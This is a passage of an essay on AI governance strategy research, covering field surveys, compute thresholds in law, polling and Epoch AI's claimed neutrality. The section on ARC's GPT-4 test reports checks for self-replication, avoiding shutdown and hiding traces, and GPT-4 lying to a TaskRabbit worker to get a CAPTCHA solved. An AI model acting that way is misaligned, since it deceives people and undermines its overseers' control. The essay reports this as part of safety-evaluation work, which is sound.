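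Another participant wondered whether any of this required organizations like FHI, or whether people blogging in their spare time would be enough. They guessed that good communicators could spread ideas without full-time researchers, but that screening ideas might need them. Many ideas sound important, but only a few are correct and important enough to justify a major change of plan, and most people can't easily tell which. The participant had joined the movement only in 2018 and called much of this guesswork. If they were right, screening would still be useful even when nobody was having big new ideas.

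### What the 2022 survey found

Two years later, Rethink Priorities tried to find out how much people in the field agreed on. In October and November 2022 it sent a survey to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied, according to its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Open Philanthropy commissioned the project, which was meant to reduce the lack of strategic clarity that Muehlhauser had described. Respondents rated 53 intermediate goals and described their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage advanced AI well.

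Michael Aird, who helped to run the survey, described the results in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*. Respondents imagined Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years, and said how excited or worried they would be, on a scale from −3 to +3. The goals they liked most included:

- securing and monitoring the world's largest clusters of AI chips
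- convincing more people at leading AI companies that advanced AI poses massive threats
- increasing American or British government spending on security features in AI chips
- improving coordination between the leading companies
- making war between great powers less likely

As Aird's team had expected, respondents disliked the idea of getting the American or British government to spend more on general AI research. People who worry about AI risk mostly don't want to speed AI up.

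Aird put the standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread around the average, at 1.3 points. It would have been 0 if everyone had given the same score, 2 if the answers had been spread evenly across the seven-point scale, and 3 if half had chosen −3 and half +3. The respondents therefore agreed more than if they had answered at random, but they were not close to unanimous. For a goal with an average score of +1, a standard deviation of 1.3 would typically put about two-thirds of the answers between −0.3 and 2.3, or from roughly neutral to fairly enthusiastic. Some respondents would probably have thought the goal harmful.

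Rethink Priorities also chose the goals in a way that probably raised agreement. It left out most ideas its own staff considered bad, but kept a few to check that others disliked them too. Respondents were also imagining a funder that many of them trusted, so a high score doesn't mean they would have welcomed just anyone pursuing the goal.

Aird saw a reasonable amount of consensus in the scores, but his overall impression was that the field disagreed quite a lot, especially about theories of victory. Some people hoped for an international system to monitor AI and enforce limits. Others wanted the United States and its allies to prevent dangerous development, or the leading companies to restrain themselves. Another plan was for one company to build an AI just capable enough to help end the period of greatest danger. Others expected humanity to muddle through with many overlapping safeguards.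 Aird guessed that most people in the field would consider most of these plans plausible, but would differ greatly on how much weight each deserved and might dismiss one or two as hopeless or reckless.

People can agree on a goal even if they disagree about the larger plan. Tracking where AI chips are would help enforce either an international treaty or the United States' own rules, so supporters of either plan can back research on it, and specialists can do that research while strategists are still arguing. But the restrictions the United States placed on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022 may strengthen an American-led plan while raising tension that could make a treaty harder to reach. No one can say whether those restrictions were a good idea until someone decides between the plans.

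The survey therefore shows moderate agreement about goals and no consensus on an overall plan. This only partly supports the view that strategy research had succeeded and could hand over to specialists. The best evidence of a handover is that several respondents, when suggesting their own goals, independently proposed setting up third-party organizations to audit AI companies or their models. They did so before Apollo Research existed and while METR was still a project inside ARC. In the interview, Aird welcomed METR's early testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of such auditing.

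But respondents also asked, unprompted, for more strategy research, and for foresight exercises and scenario analysis to work out how AI might progress and affect society. When they rated how likely further research or debate was to change their scores, the average answer was near the middle of the scale. They evidently thought the questions were still open and that further work might help.

The survey was slow to reach the people who might have used it. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced it that March in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, posting under their forum usernames (MichaelA is Aird). At first they gave the results only to people who requested access, and one reader asked why. By July they had opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because so many people had asked that they had reached the limit on individual permissions. One of the people who ran the survey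 warned in a later comment that readers might notice odd omissions because ChatGPT had come out after the survey was run. Two training programmes had nevertheless put it on their reading lists.

Surveys on other questions suggest that people in the field agree more as the question gets narrower. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers divided their probabilities among five ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe, plus an "other" category. On average they rated the scenarios about equally likely, though individual researchers held definite, conflicting views. By contrast, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, describes asking experts about 50 practices that leading AI developers might adopt. All but one had majority support. The full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), reports that 98% agreed that developers should test their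 models for dangerous capabilities before release and should let third parties audit them.

| Survey | Year | Asked | Replied | Subject | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | 2021 | 135 | 75 | How AI might cause a catastrophe | Low |
| Rethink Priorities | 2022 | 229 | 107 | Which goals a funder should pursue | Moderate |
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety* | 2023 | 92 | 51 | What AI developers should do | Very high |

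The comparison is rough, since the surveys went to different people. People also agree more easily that a company should run a test than on how to spend $25 million, because endorsing a test doesn't require them to give anything up. Even so, someone founding an organization in 2023 could have been far more confident that colleagues would support model testing than that they would support any particular theory of victory.

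### Maas's map of strategies

In *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* (2022), Matthijs Maas sorted the disagreements into 15 "strategic perspectives". Fourteen have names, and the last, "Perspective X", leaves room for views he had not thought of. Each combines assumptions about AI and politics with a theory of victory and the actions that follow from it. "Exploratory" strategists think that people know too little to act safely and should do research first, a view much like Flynn's in 2017. "Containing" strategists want to delay or prevent transformative AI. "Skeptical" strategists would wait and see, and "prioritarian" strategists would put other risks first.

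One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and thought that the field should pursue more or less all of them. Maas also preferred a mixture, which he thought was probably wise given how uncertain everyone was. He would change course in some circumstances, for example by trying to contain AI if the chance of making it safe looked extremely low. Because people could hold several perspectives at once, the count of 15 overstates how divided they were.

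Some of the perspectives conflict. Strategists who want laws designed for far more powerful AI would start talking to policymakers about such AI now, while some of those who would rather set good precedents with today's AI, or build influence for later, would avoid the subject. Helping one trusted developer win the race could also undermine an attempt to bring everybody into a joint project. If each group follows its own strategy, they may cancel out one another's work.

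Maas distinguished strategic clarity from consensus, in which nearly everyone shares one plan, and from coherence, in which different groups at least avoid undermining one another's efforts. He thought existing research was rich but had not produced much more consensus. That need not be a failure, because a field can do well with several clear plans as long as they don't undermine one another. On this view, strategy research is better judged by whether people understand why they disagree and which actions would interfere with others' efforts than by how many disagreements remain.

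Maas had planned a long series of posts, but it seemed to stop after the second. When a reader pointed this out, Maas replied that the rest would probably appear as a long report, which was still in draft. A handful of people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) had lost patience with this kind of exercise. They objected to the project itself because they thought people in AI safety already spent too much time on theories of impact, or accounts of how their work leads to a good outcome. The interviewees were not a representative sample, so it is hard to tell how common this view was.

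### Whether ideas became harder to find

The dispute resumed after *Essays on Longtermism*, a large academic anthology, came out in 2025. One reviewer imagined being a junior adviser at an organization such as Open Philanthropy, looking for new insights that should change its plans, and found surprisingly few. Some essays updated well-known ideas. Others rested on moral or factual assumptions that the reviewer rejected, or were interesting but had little practical use. One essay proposed a chain of citizens' assemblies, each rewarding the previous one for how well it had served the future. The reviewer thought this clever, but doubted that anyone would set it up in the next few decades and worried that each assembly would reward its predecessor generously, hoping to be treated the same way.

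The reviewer considered three explanations. The most likely seemed to be that academic anthologies exist to make a subject respectable rather than to announce discoveries. New ideas may also appear first in blog posts and working papers, because academic publishing is slow. Or new ideas may really be getting harder to find. The reviewer admitted that a single anthology was only weak evidence for this last explanation, and suggested a proper study comparing writings from different years and venues. The reviewer had also read only some of the essays in full.

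A commenter agreed that longtermist ideas were harder to find than in about 2017, but said the anthology had barely affected their opinion. They thought people somewhat overrated the fundamental ideas. The worry that humanity might create a second, more capable species is obvious once somebody mentions it. It becomes a reason to act only if such AI could arrive soon and its developers don't understand it well, and both are empirical questions. The commenter wanted more research that "gets into the weeds". This is a better argument for specialists than the claim that there is nothing left to discover, because it explains why their work would be more useful now than in 2005.

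The claim that ideas had run out looks weak. The reviewer's own list of insights that would have passed the test includes Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilization. It also includes more recent work on making the future much better rather than just avoiding extinction, and newer strategy groups have added to that work since 2024. Baumann said in 2020 that there had been nothing major after 2015, so people differ on what counts as major.

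More plausibly, ideas had become harder to find, as happens in many fields. Cotra expected fewer major insights once the question was no longer new, the contributor who argued for specialization thought that most of the easy ones were gone, and the reviewer took the possibility seriously. But nobody in these discussions compared the number of ideas with the number of people looking for them, which they would need to do to show a falling yield. The dates also fit poorly. If major insights had dried up by 2015, researchers were slow to react, since FHI launched its governance programme in 2017 and kept growing until just before the pandemic. A falling yield could have made generalist work gradually less attractive, but it doesn't explain why so many new organizations chose a single service in 2022 and 2023.

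### Ngo's complaint about vague concepts

Around the end of 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized strategy research for a different reason, which was that its concepts were too weak to support its conclusions. In his view, the most influential piece of strategy research was the early case that AI might take over, which came with a set of new concepts that fitted together, such as "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it. The argument that we may be living in a computer simulation has had little effect, even though it would matter enormously if it were true. Ngo thought this was partly because it gave people almost no new concepts for thinking about whatever lies outside the simulation.

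Ngo called the concepts behind longtermism and existential risk "thin" because some are vague and others are precise but arbitrary. Even "extinction" becomes unclear if everybody has uploaded their mind to a computer or been frozen in the hope of revival. "Lock-in", the idea that some set of values might become permanent, is vaguer still, and he expected the future to contain something that was neither clearly lock-in nor clearly its absence. The arbitrary concepts are like personality scales, which anyone can invent but which mostly explain nothing about how people think. He thought Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", a scheme for ranking how capable and general an AI is, had the same problem.

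Ngo worried that conclusions built on such concepts can easily flip. For example, he thought the AI safety movement had significantly sped up AI development, yet almost nobody was studying how to avoid similar mistakes. Conclusions from well-tested theories are more stable. Einstein changed what physicists meant by space and time, but engineers could keep using nearly all of Newton's practical results. Ngo therefore wanted people to develop theories as deep as probability theory or information theory, or to found new empirical sciences.

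Another participant replied by listing useful strategy research that had needed no major new concepts, including the early case for AI takeover, the vulnerable world hypothesis, Bostrom's argument that safety matters more than speed, and warnings that a small group could use AI to seize power. The participant could explain the danger of AI takeover to friends in ordinary words, by saying that AI will be much smarter than people and have different goals, so it will try to take control. Noticing such a problem doesn't require new concepts, though solving it might.

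Ngo answered that conceptual breakthroughs can be simple to state, like Galileo's laws of motion or the idea that objects on Earth obey the same rules as objects in space. Ngo also denied that noticing a problem and solving it are separate jobs. He thought that developing the concepts for a really solid case that AI is dangerous would take researchers most of the way to making it safe.

The other participant seems to have a better argument than Ngo about which problems deserve attention. It can make sense to prepare for a catastrophe without being 90% sure it will happen, and in most stories about AI takeover everybody dies, so borderline cases of extinction hardly matter. The distinction between an AI that seizes power and a person who uses AI to do so is also useful, even if some cases will be mixed, because the precautions differ. Ngo admitted that he had not fully made his case about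 power grabs. His criticism is stronger against detailed policy advice. Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation would help or harm, which is the kind of fragility Ngo described, though the other participant blamed it on the unpredictability of politics rather than on poor concepts.

Ngo's criticism does not support a shift from strategy research to single services, because he wanted deeper theory, which is even harder to measure than the work he criticized. He also complained that the field put too much effort into making people worry about risks and too little into solving them. In his view, this happened because raising an alarm wins attention quickly, while trying to understand a problem is harder and may lead nowhere. He considered evaluations mostly a way to raise awareness. An evaluator could answer that governments and companies are unlikely to pay for a solution until someone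 shows them the problem.

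## The case that policymakers wanted numbers and test results

Governments began asking for evidence of AI's risks in 2023. At a US Senate hearing that May, Senator Josh Hawley said the committee couldn't have held it a year earlier, because the technology had not yet caught the public's attention (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, official transcript, 2024). In November the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety. Officials who had rarely thought about advanced AI now had to write rules, speeches and briefings about it.

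Someone drafting a rule needs a threshold that a lawyer can apply, such as "models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP" rather than "models that could be dangerous." A minister giving a speech needs a fact that fits into one sentence, and a briefing for legislators is better with a chart. A strategy paper on whether regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or let a rival country take the lead offered none of these. According to this explanation, single-service organizations displaced the generalists because they made things officials could use.

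Officials were short of information. Many local policymakers in the United States say they feel underprepared and poorly informed when making decisions about AI. In Britain, Ian Hogarth became chair of a new government taskforce on AI in June 2023. In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), he wrote that the responsible department, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, had employed one researcher who specialized in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A department in that position would presumably have welcomed almost any help, which leaves open whether it preferred numbers and tests to strategic advice.

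### Training compute and legal thresholds

Training compute is the figure that went furthest into law. A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting arithmetic operations. Predicting one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

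President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to inform the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, as the policy analyst Samuel Hammond (2023) explained in testimony to the House of Representatives that December. Hammond thought the order's use of a defence production law might be controversial but was warranted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

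| Model or rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| US threshold for biological models | 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 32 |
| US general threshold | 10²⁶ | 320 |

A model with a trillion parameters would cross the EU threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and the American one after about 17 trillion. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024) estimated that a training run would cost roughly $10 million at the EU threshold and $100 million at the American one. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which such rules affect. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including Mistral in France. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than its lawmakers had expected.

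There is no good evidence that officials in Washington or Brussels used Epoch's data to choose either threshold, though the data would have helped, because they show how much compute existing models used and therefore which companies a threshold would cover. Both thresholds are round powers of ten, which looks more like a rough judgement than a calculation from a dataset. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, describes the organization's influence at some length without claiming credit for a threshold. As an example of what Epoch might do, he mentions estimating how many developers a threshold would affect and pointing out that the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small.

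There is clearer evidence that Epoch helped officials apply the thresholds afterwards. Sevilla co-wrote a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on how to measure training compute (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), which was published after the AI Act became law. The centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* summarizes two methods. One starts from the number of parameters, as in the rule of thumb above. The other multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

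According to the summary, compute is difficult to estimate for models with complex architectures. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion per token, a regulator who puts the full trillion into the formula will overestimate its training compute tenfold, which is the gap between the EU and American thresholds. Once a government has written a compute threshold into law, it needs people who understand details like this, and strategists usually don't.

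The British government used Epoch's work before either threshold was in force. Its discussion paper for the 2023 summit, *Frontier AI* (2023), reprinted Epoch's chart of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. It also cited Epoch's researchers for the finding that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, or almost sixfold a year. At that pace, training compute would pass the EU's threshold and reach the American one, which was ten times higher, only about 16 months later.

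But officials can have trouble checking even a number that is easy to quote. According to a footnote in the discussion paper, spending on compute had grown by about 200% a year while the cost of compute had fallen by about 30% a year. Together these rates imply that compute grew by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3, each year, or roughly 2 million over a decade rather than 55 million. The figures may cover different models or periods, but two civil servants who chose different totals for their speeches could have differed by a factor of 25.

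Epoch's staff have also worked directly with officials. Epoch AI (2026) reports that during 2025 it briefed members of the US Congress and consulted for the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also says the Federal Reserve has cited its work. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, helped write an international scientific report on AI safety for governments (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues). The report lists Saif Khan, whose semiconductor papers Muehlhauser had taken two years to appreciate, as the American representative.

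Compute is popular with regulators partly because they can measure it before anyone has tested the model. At the Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing models above a threshold of capabilities, which is closer to what worries people but much harder to define. The Brussels regulation think tank CERRE (2025) warned that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as AI techniques change. Epoch can report how much compute a model used, but somebody else has to decide which risks the rule is meant to reduce and whether compute is still a good guide to them. Two governments chose compute anyway, which is probably the best evidence that officials wanted numbers, even somewhat less relevant ones.

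### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how more than 50 outside experts had helped test for them. OpenAI gave ARC early access to look for "power-seeking", and ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help.

ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this system, running on a cloud computing service with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up more copies of itself and protect itself from being shut down. The tasks included tricking a particular person into giving up information, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

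ARC's finding that the model was ineffective at replicating itself was preliminary. ARC had tested only earlier versions, and the one OpenAI released could handle longer texts and solve some problems better. ARC had also been unable to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks. The system card therefore recommends that ARC fine-tune and test the final version to reach a reliable conclusion.

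One incident attracted far more attention than the result. GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned in writing that it should invent an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* later explained that the story had received more attention than ARC anticipated, and that people had helped the system when it got stuck on problems that seemed trivial. Readers remembered the lie, although the test had found that the model couldn't do what ARC was worried about. This counts against the idea that the audience wanted measurements.

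The British government took more interest in the testing itself. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it would work with ARC Evals to assess risks in the run-up to the summit, and mentioned that ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. ARC co-founder Paul Christiano joined the Taskforce's advisory board. The government's discussion paper also drew on later research by ARC Evals, including findings that AI agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten stories on the BBC's website and failed to identify a company's newest employees.

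The Taskforce's choice of partners is strong evidence that policymakers wanted numbers and test results. Besides ARC Evals, it announced partnerships with a cybersecurity firm, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new ways to govern technology. The Taskforce wanted the Project's founders to help build evaluations of AI's social effects, though their governance work might also have suited them to give strategic advice. It named no generalist strategy group as a partner. However, the Prime Minister had set up the Taskforce to evaluate risk, so its choices show only what one new team needed, not what the whole government wanted.

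American senators were also interested in tests. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the May 2023 hearing, asked Altman whether independent laboratories should give AI models scorecards, like the nutrition labels on food. He pointed out that a federal agency already did something similar for facial recognition. Altman thought the scorecards were a great idea. He had told the senators earlier that OpenAI spent over six months testing GPT-4 with outside help, although he did not name ARC in his opening statement.

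Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, agreed about the labels but warned that they would be hard to get right. If a test's questions were in a model's training data, its score is a poor guide to how it will handle a new problem. Evaluators would need companies to tell them what was in the training data.

Britain then built its own testing laboratory. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which later explained that part of its goal for the summit had been to "ground the discussion in the evidence", so the event opened with demonstrations by the Taskforce's researchers. The institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of its own tests. The government evidently wanted test results badly enough to produce them itself, which could eventually leave less work for outside evaluators.

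A test cannot settle whether a company should release a model. ARC's finding that GPT-4 was bad at replicating itself may have made the launch look safer, but it had no bearing on whether the launch would push competitors to hurry. OpenAI separately asked expert forecasters how its approach to releasing GPT-4 might affect the race between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch more quietly would each reduce racing, but OpenAI still launched in March.

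### Polls and legislators

It is harder to show that legislators used polls, because most of the evidence comes from the people supplying them. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes a survey of 2,830 likely voters in House districts, and reports that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were excited about its potential for growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, presented the results as a message to lawmakers that voters wanted legislation. This shows that the pollsters and their allies thought lawmakers would care, but not that any lawmaker changed position.

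A poll can still help a legislator who has already decided. Suppose a senator supports safety rules but worries about looking hostile to business. If a poll finds that most voters in both parties want such rules, the senator can quote it to colleagues. Polls would then affect how confidently politicians argue for a policy, and perhaps whether a bill gets a vote, but not what the bill contains.

The wording of survey questions matters a great deal because opponents will look for faults in it. A survey that the AI Policy Institute (2025) ran with the newsletter Transformer asked about cybersecurity requirements for AI and gave one argument on each side. Supporters said the requirements would protect vital systems "from foreign adversaries like China". Opponents called them "burdensome regulation" that would deter innovation and make AI less widely available. Respondents sided with the supporters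 by 64% to 15%, with 21% unsure. The results were almost identical among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

Giving both sides is better than asking only whether people support a rule. But the arguments were not equally vivid, since one was about a foreign threat and the other was about a burden. If the opponents had warned that the requirements would slow American companies and help China overtake them, the result might have been closer. The question also didn't measure how much respondents cared or what they would give up, and someone can favour cybersecurity requirements without ever letting the issue affect their vote.

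A later survey, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), tested whether support survived changes in wording. It found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted the most powerful AI systems to have a guaranteed off switch. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but this does not cover errors caused by the question. Few people would probably oppose an off switch unless the question mentioned a drawback.

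The wording of a question doesn't always change people's answers about AI much. In 2023, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of people supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, depending on the wording. A bigger worry may be that people form an opinion on the spot because a pollster asks for one. Legislators who rely on such answers could find that support disappears once voters hear opposing arguments.

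### Official use of conceptual research

Officials used conceptual work as well as numbers. In July 2023, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which did not depend on a new dataset or test. The paper argued that the most capable models need special rules because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, developers would struggle to prevent misuse once a model was in use, and models could spread quickly. It proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report on their work, and gain the power to enforce compliance.

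Two months later the British government added the word "frontier" to its taskforce's name, and in October the American executive order introduced reporting requirements. The timing fits the idea that the paper influenced both governments but doesn't prove it, since AI companies were using the word too. Officials may also have taken the term from the paper without its definition. The British government defined frontier AI by how capable a model was compared with the best existing ones, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had included only models that might threaten public safety.

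The sources of the British discussion paper provide firmer evidence. It cited Dafoe and a model of AI races that Bostrom had developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman to explain why companies might neglect safety in a race. It cited *Superintelligence* to support the claim that an AI with unintended goals might try to reduce human control. Work by FHI's researchers appeared in the same government document as Epoch's charts and ARC Evals' results. The paper used the numbers mostly to show how quickly AI was improving and what it could do, and the conceptual research to explain why this was a concern.

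The UK government also published material about the future that nobody could have measured. It lists a report on scenarios for AI in 2030 among the documents released with the discussion paper. Another of those documents, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), includes the judgement that open-source models would almost certainly keep improving but remain behind the leading ones. Dividing the future into scenarios is close to what Flynn and Garfinkel recommended in 2017.

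Strategists helped create even the demand for evaluations. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself because theorists had argued that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Without that argument, it would seem unimportant whether a chatbot can rent a server. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, made the general case for testing models for dangerous capabilities, partly to keep policymakers informed. The paper was conceptual, and its authors included both Dafoe and Christiano. The British discussion paper cited it on the limits of such tests.

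Citations probably understate the influence of ideas. The sociologist Carol Weiss studied how American officials used social science in the 1970s and found that they seldom based a decision directly on a study's results. More often, research gradually changed how they understood a problem, and they forgot where the ideas had come from. Officials have to name a source when they quote a growth rate, but not when they warn of a race to the bottom. If officials working on AI do the same, counting citations will make Epoch look more influential than FHI, whether or not it was.

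Officials also often get numbers through groups that do broader work. Anderljung told Epoch that it was among the organizations he cited most often. A policy specialist in Berlin used Epoch's data on AI computing clusters in a report on Germany's strategy, and the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. In such cases, the organization that supplied the figures depends on someone else to make the argument in which officials see them.

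Government commissions provided only part of Epoch's funding. The British government commissioned work from Epoch several times, and Epoch charges its clients at least as much as industry consultants do. It completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025, but its clients included AI companies and investors as well as public bodies, and donations still paid for much of its work. Officials' interest may have mattered mainly because it reassured philanthropists that their grants were having an effect. That interest came too late to explain why Epoch was founded.

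Demand for broader advice has grown too. GovAI reports in its review of 2025 that government bodies and AI companies requested its researchers' expertise more often. That year, its researchers also studied what data governments need to understand AI's effects on the economy.

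## The case that a narrow service looked neutral

People can use a dataset without agreeing with whoever compiled it. Suppose one senator thinks AI could kill everyone and another thinks that is science fiction. Both can quote the same chart of training compute, the first to argue for safety rules and the second to argue for more power stations. A strategy paper recommending licences is useful only to the first senator, and whoever writes it has to defend every assumption behind the recommendation. If there are five assumptions and a reader has an independent 80% chance of accepting each, the reader has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of accepting all five. The real figure would be higher, because people who accept one assumption tend to accept the others, but still below 80%.

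Test results can work the same way. A sceptic could cite ARC's finding that GPT-4 was bad at copying itself, while a worried reader could cite its lie to a TaskRabbit worker. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work even though he disagrees with both. Founders who wanted their work used by people with differing views had good reason to offer one narrow service and keep quiet about strategy.

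### Porter's argument about numbers and distrust

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and social scientists often turned to numbers because of political and administrative pressure, rather than to copy a method that had worked in physics. According to his summary in UCLA's *Theodore Porter*, a calculation that follows fixed rules leaves less room for personal judgement, so it appeals to a public that distrusts elites and even experts. The book's description on Goodreads adds that numbers matter most where elites are weak and people are suspicious of private negotiation.

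Ravetz's review *In Numbers We Trust* (1997) describes some of Porter's cases. Accountants and actuaries in Victorian England defeated a government attempt to standardize insurance firms' accounts. They asked officials to rely on their professional skill instead, and had enough standing to succeed. The US Army Corps of Engineers had to look impartial while keeping Congress happy, and became an early user of cost-benefit analysis. High-energy physicists depend less on formal procedures than one might expect, because they know one another well enough to judge whose results to believe.

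Like the physicists, FHI's members tested ideas in conversation with colleagues they trusted, and Oxford's name gave them standing with everyone else. A new organization with a handful of staff had no such standing. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Many of the new organizations also had ties to effective altruism, whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run FTX.

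In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that the three senators leading on AI legislation under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one. Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. A congressional aide who had read the story might well have distrusted a strategy paper funded by Open Philanthropy, but could have checked Epoch's charts, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

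Porter's argument fits the officials who used the numbers better than the organizations that produced them. The Corps used calculations to defend its decisions, while Epoch and METR had no public decisions to defend. The dates are also a problem. Epoch started work before FTX collapsed, when ties to effective altruism were mostly an advantage, and the Politico story came out after all four single-service organizations described earlier were running. The academics' disdain was older and could have influenced the founders, but it had not stopped FHI from growing.

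### How Epoch's description of itself changed

Epoch AI made its clearest claim to neutrality in June 2025, when Sevilla published its mission statement. Its staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society, and he called it "decidedly neutral" on the question. It would take on projects that might speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. It might point out the consequences of a policy, but it would not officially recommend one. By then, two of its founders had left for organizations based on very different beliefs. Marius Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, and Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to do people's jobs.

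Sevilla also listed what Epoch considers before it accepts a partner:

- whether the project will deepen its understanding of AI
- whether the partner makes important decisions about AI
- whether the public will see the results
- whether Epoch can learn from the partner
- whether the price is right

Reducing catastrophic risk is not on the list, although someone who cares about it could choose the same partners.

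In its introductory announcement in 2022, Epoch AI said it "works to support AI strategy" and did not claim to be neutral. Its forecasts were meant for grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers. It worked closely with Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy, and had an adviser from Open Philanthropy. One founder had the title of strategy specialist and was responsible for drawing out policy implications for the AI governance community.

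One reader of the announcement worried that research on scaling could make people more excited about building larger models, and noted that *The Economist* had presented Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". A member of Epoch AI replied that the team had dropped a project or cut information from an article at least three times because of concerns such as drawing attention to a topic. The member also thought that people in AI safety had become too secretive, and doubted that talking about scaling would make companies invest much more. Still, an organization neutral about AI progress would have no obvious reason to withhold information that might speed it up.

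Neutrality therefore looks more like a later description of Epoch than a reason for founding it. In 2022 its main audience already worried about transformative AI and did not need it to look neutral. Sevilla wrote in April 2025 that he had co-founded Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He was replying to effective altruists who considered Epoch a safety organization and were upset that people from it had started Mechanize. Others in the discussion said that Epoch had never been one. The June statement came out less than two months later and mentioned Mechanize, so Sevilla may have written it partly to settle that argument. The founders may have wanted to look neutral in 2022 without saying so, but there is little sign of it.

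The explanation works even less well for Apollo Research, which planned from the start to advise lawmakers, and for the AI Policy Institute, which is openly an advocacy group. Hiring YouGov may have made the institute's polls more credible, but it didn't make the institute look neutral.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over who had paid for one of Epoch's products tested how much it mattered to look neutral. On 7 November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best AI models could solve about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25%. Hours earlier, Epoch had posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper with a line thanking OpenAI for its support. Neither Epoch nor OpenAI had said publicly before that day that OpenAI was involved.

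More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Its source was a January 2025 forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which brought the arrangement to wide attention. Meyer (2025) called it a benchmarking scandal in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*.

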